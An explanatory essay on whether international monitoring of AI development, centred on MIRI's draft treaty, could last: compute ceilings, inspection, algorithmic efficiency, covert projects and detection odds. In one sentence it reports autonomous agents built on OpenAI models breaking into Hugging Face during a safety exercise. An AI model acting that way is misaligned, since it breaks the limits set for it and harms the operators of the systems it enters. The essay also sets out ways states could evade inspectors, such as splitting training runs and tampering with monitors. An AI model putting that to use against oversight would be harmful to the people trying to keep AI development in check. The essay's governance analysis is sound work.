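# Can International Monitoring of AI Development Be Permanent, and How Could It End?

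## What would be monitored, and why its end is in question

International monitoring of AI development is a proposed form of arms control. States would agree on how powerful an AI system anyone may build, and inspectors would check the chips, data centres and research groups through which someone could break the agreement. No such arrangement exists, but there are several proposals. The fullest is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with numbers they describe as best guesses.

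The draft is based on how developers build AI today. A modern AI system is a very large neural network. Developers produce its behaviour through training, an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numerical settings (the model's weights) until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As of 2025, more capable models had generally needed larger training runs.

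Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their main reason is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. They argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could permanently disempower humanity, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI proposes keeping existing systems in use but banning training above an agreed level until alignment is solved, which could take decades.

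### The limits and the inspectors

Each state that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin, because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. They would have preferred to cap capability itself, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they cap compute instead. Older models would remain in use, and many can't be recalled because they are free to download. To prevent substantial upgrades to models that predate the treaty, the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on their further training.

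Developers could still train new models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, under supervision. They would first hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods from an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical staff could order a pause. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The draft also leaves room for some systems, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, to exceed the main ceiling with oversight.

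Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute only if they know where the chips are. The draft treaty measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold also follows from how long training would take. Running in a low-precision format at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster just small enough to escape inspection would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the supervised band begins, in 7.3 days. A run of the forbidden size, 10^24 FLOP, would take two years, which is too slow to be practical.

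Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors at a declared facility would mainly need to distinguish inference, which the treaty allows, from large-scale training. They could use cameras, measure power draw and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. A cruder method would be to allow only slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slow cables would confine a cluster to inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

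The draft leaves inference largely free because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by their own work. It warns that once a model could cause catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, merely by running, a treaty would also need controls on inference, and that these would be more invasive. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts how autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026. This is far from building superintelligence, but a treaty signed now would start from stronger models than those the draft considered.

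The draft limits research as well as compute, because better algorithms would let AI capability rise even if the limit on compute stayed the same. States would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Ideas are harder to track than chips, which are bulky and come from a handful of factories, so inspectors of research would depend on interviews with researchers, records of who works where, auditors inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

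A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus. Beneath it, a technical body would track chips, maintain the list of approved methods and propose changes to the thresholds. Its director could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Any member state could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, but the consensus rule would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own soil. Each of the two would also run its own verification through its intelligence services, with access to everything the technical body collects, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. Member states could impose sanctions on anyone who persisted in building superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy the hardware.

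### Monitoring, limit and treaty

Whether all this could be permanent is three separate questions, because the monitoring, the limit and the treaty need not last equally long. Monitoring is the inspectors' continuing knowledge of where the chips are and how they are being used. The limit is the ceiling, currently 10^24 FLOP in the draft, and the restrictions on research. The treaty is the legal commitment that gives inspectors their access and the council its power to set the ceiling.

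The draft treaty allows the limit to change while everything else stays in place. The council could raise it to 10^25 FLOP without an amendment, and inspectors would have no less to do, since they would still have to check that a run declared at 10^25 FLOP was not really 10^26. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are already monitored but not banned under the draft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier research agenda from MIRI, similarly distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development, from the halt itself. It recommends building the capacity first, and argues that even people who doubt the danger from misaligned AI have reasons to want it, including terrorism and international instability. If those reasons are sound, they would still apply after a halt ended.

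The same inspectors could also check compliance with quite different limits, so a decision to inspect does not settle what to forbid. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. They could check a ban on AI systems designing their own successors, a cap on some kinds of further training, or a rule that a given data centre may run only finished models. The commentary argues that the scheme is feasible, but nobody has tried it between rival powers.

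Monitoring can also end before the rest of an agreement does. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. It provided for thirteen years of inspections at former production sites, and the ban stayed in force after they ended.

Withdrawal from the treaty would be a much more abrupt ending. Inspectors would lose their right of access at the same moment as the ceiling lost its legal force, and other states would not know what the departing state was doing. To guard against this, the drafters would let the council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile them under the treaty's protection, leave, and race ahead. They want to protect the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to build a prohibited system once it has decided to break the limits. A government that wanted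 to wind the arrangement down safely would have good reason to raise the ceiling first and end inspections last.

### MIRI's answer on permanence

MIRI does not claim that a halt could hold indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argued for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's companion website, answers no and gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. Research probably cannot be stopped completely and with enough time would yield far more efficient ways of making AI, or some rogue actor would eventually get round the ban. It also argues that such a regime should not last forever even if it could, so it would need an off-ramp, a development or procedure that would let the restrictions end without the danger they were meant to prevent.

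These claims need to be assessed differently because one is a forecast and the other is a value judgement. The forecast is that a ban will probably fail eventually, but it has no date, and a failure after five years would mean something very different from a failure after eighty. The judgement that a ban ought to end does not depend on the forecast being right.

Both reasons, more efficient training methods and a successful rogue actor, concern the ban, although the question is about monitoring. More efficient methods would undermine the ban's ceiling because a dangerous training run would fit beneath it. They would also undermine inspection because the run would fit on computers that nobody monitors. A rogue actor who succeeded would have evaded the inspectors or defied them without being stopped. Neither reason is an argument against keeping inspectors after governments deliberately raise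 the limit, as long as dangerous training still needs many chips.

The draft treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. It sketches conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves them open to debate. It also concedes that lasting as long as necessary "may not be practical". Leaders might come to fear that a secret project was close to superintelligence despite the treaty. They would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That pressure could end the restrictions before it was safe to lift them.

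### Where matters stood in November 2026

As of the end of November 2026, no international agreement limits AI training. People in the industry have called for one, or for something milder. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

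The United States and China, on which the MIRI draft depends, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at a summit in Washington in late September. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American version has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI". President Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

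Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

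Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The guardrails seem inconsistent with his remarks in Shenzhen that same week, when he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

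Neither government has announced any measure that would cap a training run or admit a foreign inspector to a data centre. Scher and colleagues did not expect that to happen quickly. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and working up to the full treaty over time. A working incident channel would fit the early part of that plan, but the later parts may not follow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected more dialogue when he spoke ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, but in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

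## How more efficient training weakens a limit on computing power

How long the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would remain useful depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in network designs, training data and training procedures.

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor g every year. A run that needs C0 operations today will need C0/g^t after t years, and it will fit within a smaller budget C after

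t = ln(C0/C) / ln(g) years.

For example, C0 could be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had published an estimate by September 2025. C could be a year's work on 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside the inspected facilities. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the 16 chips deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so C0/C is 2,500. If the requirement falls threefold a year, t is 7.8 divided by 1.1, or about 7 years. After that, someone could match the model from the larger run by training for a year on 16 uninspected chips.

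| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Years until the run fits under the 10^24 ceiling | Years until it fits on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 15 | 19 |
| 3× | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The middle column matters because supervised runs under the ceiling are legal. If training efficiency triples every year, each operation will achieve 243 times as much after five years, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

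The starting figures are uncertain, but they matter less than g. For example, Scher and colleagues assume that the 16 chips run faster, in a low-precision format, which shortens the time from 7.1 years to 6.3. The target is a bigger unknown. People already use models of the size in the example, so matching one in secret would not by itself be a catastrophe, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Each tenfold increase in C0 adds 2.1 years at 3×, or 1.3 years at 6×.

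### How fast efficiency has improved

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), measured how much compute a developer needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The usual estimate is that training efficiency for language models triples each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, then adjusted it, allowing the same size and amount of data to produce a lower error each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a total gain of roughly 22,000×.

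Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks and allowing for the difficulty of each. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe. The data sufficed for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

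That result is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The second Llama family alone gives 4× a year, the third gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The ceiling would not erode at 1×, and the gap in the example would close in two years at 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their size, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

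MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year, based on a line fitted through the models that used training compute most efficiently between 2023 and 2025. Part of the difference is that the 2024 paper was about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while the MIRI estimate includes post-training, the further training that follows. Some of the gain may also be illusory, because developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests, and models trained to reason at length save training compute partly by using more at inference.

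The high figure may still apply to a covert project that only wants to match existing models, because it could copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. A project trying to surpass every existing model would have nobody to copy, so a rate based on catching up probably overstates how fast it would move.

Several other estimates are close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with another study's 3×. These estimates are uncertain even though they roughly agree. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the evidence points to the computing power needed for a given capability falling several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions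 could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suggests that most of the gain might come from better data rather than better algorithms, in which case a ban aimed at algorithms would leave much of it unaffected.

### Would a halt slow the improvement?

These estimates come from years when compute budgets for notable models grew by about 4× a year. Some of the efficiency gains may depend on that growth, which a halt would stop.

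Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000× gain. They trained small models with particular improvements removed and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than 10×. Even with published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, the total was below 100×. Most of the rest seems to have come from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The researchers estimate this advantage at about 77× at 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, about 350× at 2023 levels.

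Their reconstruction gives 2.1× a year instead of 2.8×, which would lengthen the 7 years in the example to 10.5. They also conclude that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Some methods help only in large runs, and researchers limited to small runs might never notice them.

This finding favors a halt, but it may not help the draft treaty much. Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in very small runs of around 10^16 FLOP, where the whole gain since 2012 might be only 20×. The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times higher. Even the 16 unmonitored chips would deliver, in one year, about 15 times the compute that they use to represent 2023. Developers under the halt would keep the transformer's advantage and lose only future methods that need more than 10^24 FLOP to be worthwhile. The finding is also extrapolated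 a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters (weights), and doesn't cover recent advances in reasoning.

Inventing a method can take much less computing power than using it at full scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and the draft treaty leaves up to 16 unmonitored. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, although some of those needed many chips to test. The transformer's advantage may have grown with scale, but the experiments in the original paper revealed it using a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours.

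Discoveries are taking more compute, however. Among innovations that took a significant amount, the total compute used grew by about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, by 2028 the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and limits at that level might slow progress. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models, because some improvements work at low levels of compute. A halt would therefore probably lower g, but nobody has shown that g would fall close to 1.

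### Jumps, other kinds of AI and cheaper chips

A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. If a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor J, it brings the date in the formula forward by ln(J)/ln(g) years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress at 3× a year. The 77× that Gundlach and colleagues found would equal about four years. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the resulting models cost much more to run. Governments could plan for a steady 3× a year because they would see the treaty weakening, but a jump might give them little warning.

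A different kind of AI could make the ceiling irrelevant. Scher and colleagues think approaches other than deep learning, the large neural networks behind today's systems, would probably need far less computing, and they concede that their treaty would not survive if one succeeded. They mention systems modelled on the brain as one candidate. As evidence that much better methods exist, they cite the fact that people learn from far less data than current models do. This shows that efficient learning is possible, but gives little indication of how soon anyone will build a machine that does it.

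Better methods could also come from research into how existing models work, which many people would regard as safety work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who raise this possibility in a footnote to *If Anyone Builds It*, expect that a partial understanding of these models would be enough to build much more efficient AI long before anyone understood them well enough to align it. If they are right, an exemption for safety research would leave a gap in the restrictions.

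Chips are getting cheaper too, although more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year. Because the treaty's limit is measured in computing power, a faster chip would use up more of the 16-chip allowance. Cheaper hardware therefore does not directly weaken the rule, but it does let more people afford a cluster close to the limit. After five years at 1.3×, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $135,000. The proposed ban on designing better AI chips should slow this trend.

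### Restricting the research

The simplest response would be to keep lowering the limits. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to lower the training ceiling whenever a dangerous model could fit beneath it, and inspect smaller clusters. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, inspectors who began with clusters above 16 H100s would need to cover clusters above five after one year, and single chips by the third, to keep the same assurance. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so.

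MIRI therefore proposes to restrict the research itself. The restrictions could be useful without stopping every advance. In the example, the unmonitored chips would stay inadequate for 30 years if g fell to about 1.3, and for 80 years if it fell to 1.1. But the slower the general trend, the more years a single secret discovery would take away. At 1.3× a year, a jump of 7.2× would use up seven and a half of the 30 years.

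Under the draft, a division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that no one may do. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting the forbidden research. The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979 the government took a magazine to court over its plan to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

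Verification would rely mainly on the small number of people who can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of a group that small, and Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Supervised training runs offer another check, because an unapproved technique in one would be a sign of hidden research. They would also give the technical body some idea of how far methods had advanced despite the ban.

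The number of people able to do this research may be much larger than the small group of leading researchers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large programme, but acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Even a government with no secret research would then struggle to prove to its rivals that it had none.

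In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready each measure is. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking key researchers, but judged that defining which research to ban and monitoring researchers' computers would both take significant further effort. These ratings cover only technology, and the political obstacles may be larger. If Epoch AI is right about data, the banned research will be especially hard to define, because collecting better text for a permitted medical model may look much like collecting it for a forbidden general one.

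These measures would probably stop open publication and make a large secret programme risky, but inspectors could not rule out that a small group was making progress. Nor would they know the true value of g, because a secret improvement would not appear in any data until somebody used it. The council would therefore base its ceiling on the methods it knew about and could not account for the secret ones that posed the risk.

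### Research by models that already exist

All these checks assume that AI research needs human researchers. If existing models could do the research, a government would not have to recruit anyone, and inspectors would have nobody to interview. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

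A state might not have to hide the chips, since the draft leaves inference largely unrestricted. Thousands of copies of a permitted model could work on better algorithms in a declared data centre, and from the outside this could look like any other use. Requiring chips built only for inference would not prevent this, since the research would itself be inference.

That freedom depends on how Scher and colleagues judged the models of August 2025. A year later, Barnett still assumed that governments could safely let people run the models available then. But he also warned that companies were racing to automate AI research, and that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous progress on its own. His assumption is therefore a judgement about the models of 2026 rather than a test result, and it could prove wrong before any treaty takes effect.

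How much such models could achieve during a halt depends on what else the research needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour, computing for experiments, computing to run the AI researchers, and computing for training. A halt would leave plenty of capacity to run AI researchers but would restrict experiments and training. Progress would then depend on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

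The evidence on this is thin and mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for computing. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In a second model, where experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the estimated substitution is close to zero, and extra researchers achieve little without extra computing. The paper cautions that its data on computing and wages are limited. If the second model is closer to the truth, a halt would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. Many of the innovations that Barnett catalogued needed few chips, which supports the first model for the past, but the rising cost of new ones gives some support to the second.

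Human labour might also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing shortages aside and models what happens as AI takes over research tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so those that only people can do hold back the rest, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. In this model, better technology lets AI do more of the tasks and also gets more AI research out of each chip. A halt would mostly block the first effect, because developers could not train much more capable models. People would still have to do the tasks that existing models cannot, and inspectors can interview those people. But developers could still get more research out of each chip, since running the same model with less computing power amounts to adding researchers. This is an inference from a theoretical model, and human labour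 would be a weak limit if existing models can already do nearly all the tasks.

One partial remedy is to have developers write a ban on AI research into the rules their models follow. Barnett and colleagues rate this as technically ready. It could work for models a company runs on its own servers, although it might also rule out automated research on alignment. It would be much less effective for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to ignore such rules, and the draft treaty does not require permission for training below 10^22 FLOP.

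Once a model could do substantial AI research, inspectors would need either to recognise forbidden work as it ran or to confirm that chips ran only approved models, even on small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. Governments could not solve the problem by agreeing to delete the model, because the largest downloadable models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and there is no known way to prove that every copy is gone.

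## Covert projects, and chip controls meant to prevent them

More efficient methods would weaken a halt even if every state obeyed it, and some might not. A member could run a covert project, which is AI development hidden from inspectors in breach of the agreement. A state that never joined could build a prohibited system openly.

The larger a covert project is, the easier it is to notice. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park. By contrast, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves uninspected would fit in two servers.

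### What inspectors would see and what they would miss

AI chips leave records when they are made, when they are sold and when their owner claims a tax deduction for them. Fithian argues that few American businesses would hide $10 million of computers from the tax authorities, because they would lose a large deduction. New chips are easier to trace than old ones, since a few factories make virtually all high-end chips. But Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

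Electricity use would reveal the largest projects. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city. Ten thousand need 7 megawatts, which is normal for a factory, and 16 need about 11 kilowatts, which is normal for a shop. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records could help show that nobody has moved chips to an unmonitored site, without inspectors entering it.

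Inspectors would learn more by going inside data centres, but governments may keep them out of military ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and Barnett sees this as some precedent.

A government could also deceive inspectors at a declared site by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Even the suspicion of tampering could be damaging, because monitoring is of little use if rivals don't believe the results. States might then have to keep their chips switched off and lose the economic benefits of running existing models.

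A covert project could avoid large sites by splitting its training across many small ones. Ten thousand chips could be divided into 625 clusters of 16, and the draft treaty would not require anyone to declare them. AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to train models this way. Barnett suggests that possible countermeasures include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, and having intelligence agencies search for the operators directly. He adds that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

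The people involved are another source of information. A project with 100,000 chips needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom could inform an inspector or a foreign government, while a project of ten people has far fewer potential informants. Almost every detection method works best against large projects, but dangerous projects can become smaller as training becomes more efficient.

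### States outside the agreement

Inspectors have no right to enter a state that hasn't joined the agreement. Barnett thinks that other countries could manage a small number of such states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but that tracking would become infeasible if those states had enough chips.

Critics point to the spread of nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries were recognised nuclear powers when states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It credits American power more than the treaty with stopping others. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test, so this record is mostly evidence about states outside an agreement. A halt on AI could also tolerate fewer failures. The nuclear treaty has continued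 with nine nuclear-armed states, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a single misaligned superintelligence could be fatal.

A superpower outside the agreement would be the hardest case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own without losing its lead. The blogger josefely (2026) disagrees, arguing in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown would not work. ChinaTalk's conclusion is more persuasive for a slowdown than for a lasting halt, because a rival with nobody to copy progresses more slowly but will eventually overtake a country that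 has stopped.

### The chance of catching a covert project in time

Nobody has measured how likely inspectors would be to catch a covert AI project, and few estimates have been published. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives figures from an economic model of two rival countries. The figures are illustrative because many of the model's inputs are assumptions and others come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

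Both countries in the model agree to pause, with one about six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. That is twice its original lag, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. Discovery after those 12 months would come too late. If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, their chance of doing so within w months is

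1 − e^(−mw).

The follower will comply if the risk of discovery outweighs what it would gain by cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12 months is enough, which corresponds to a monthly discovery rate, m, of 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project, and a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undiscovered for the 12 months. Monitoring that can deter a government that weighs the risk carefully may therefore offer little protection against one that is reckless or mistaken.

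Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. In the example, the highest detection rate that both would pay for is 0.056 discoveries a month, which gives a 49% chance of catching a covert project within 12 months. A 90% chance would need a rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times as high.

The time available to detect a secret project also shrinks. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it began. A follower that resumed development after one year of compliance would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a project would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. By month 18.9, adequate monitoring would cost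 more than the countries were willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay this until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. One assumption in the model is that losing the lead is decisive, yet in one simulation the leader falls behind, restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would slow the growth in computing power that shrinks the window, but better algorithms could still shrink it.

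### Why a small yearly risk matters

Whether a regime could be permanent depends on the yearly chance, h, that someone evades it. This is roughly the chance that someone makes a serious attempt that year, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it in time. If one attempt begins every 20 years on average and 68% of attempts succeed, h is 3.4%. To reduce h to 1% with attempts equally frequent, governments would have to stop 80% of them.

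If h is the same every year, the regime survives n years with probability (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly chance of successful evasion (h) | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% |

If h were 3%, the regime would probably fail within 23 years. Risks from different actors also add up. If 20 governments or groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, h would be about 2%.

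If the yearly risk of failure, h, stayed constant above zero, the regime would be certain to fail eventually, because its chance of surviving n years, (1 − h)^n, approaches zero as n grows. For the regime to have a chance of lasting forever, the risk would have to shrink fast enough for the sum of all future yearly risks to be finite. For example, if h began at 2% and fell by a tenth every year, the risks would add up to 20%, and the regime would have an 82% chance of never failing. But if h were 2% divided by the number of the year (2% in the first year, 1% in the second, two-thirds of a percent in the third), the sum would grow without limit. The regime would then have a 90% chance of surviving its first century but would still be certain to fail eventually.

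Governments might reasonably be satisfied with that. They would have more reason to worry if the risk grew, which could happen if training became more efficient. If h began at 0.5% and rose by a tenth every year, the regime would have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 10% chance of lasting 40.

Uncertainty about h makes the long-term outlook somewhat better. Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The regime's chance of surviving 50 years is then 58%, compared with 46% if h were known to be the average of the two. If the regime did survive that long, the odds would be more than four to one that the yearly risk was 0.1%. But a good record would be less reassuring if better algorithms were making evasion easier.

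### A pause built into the chips

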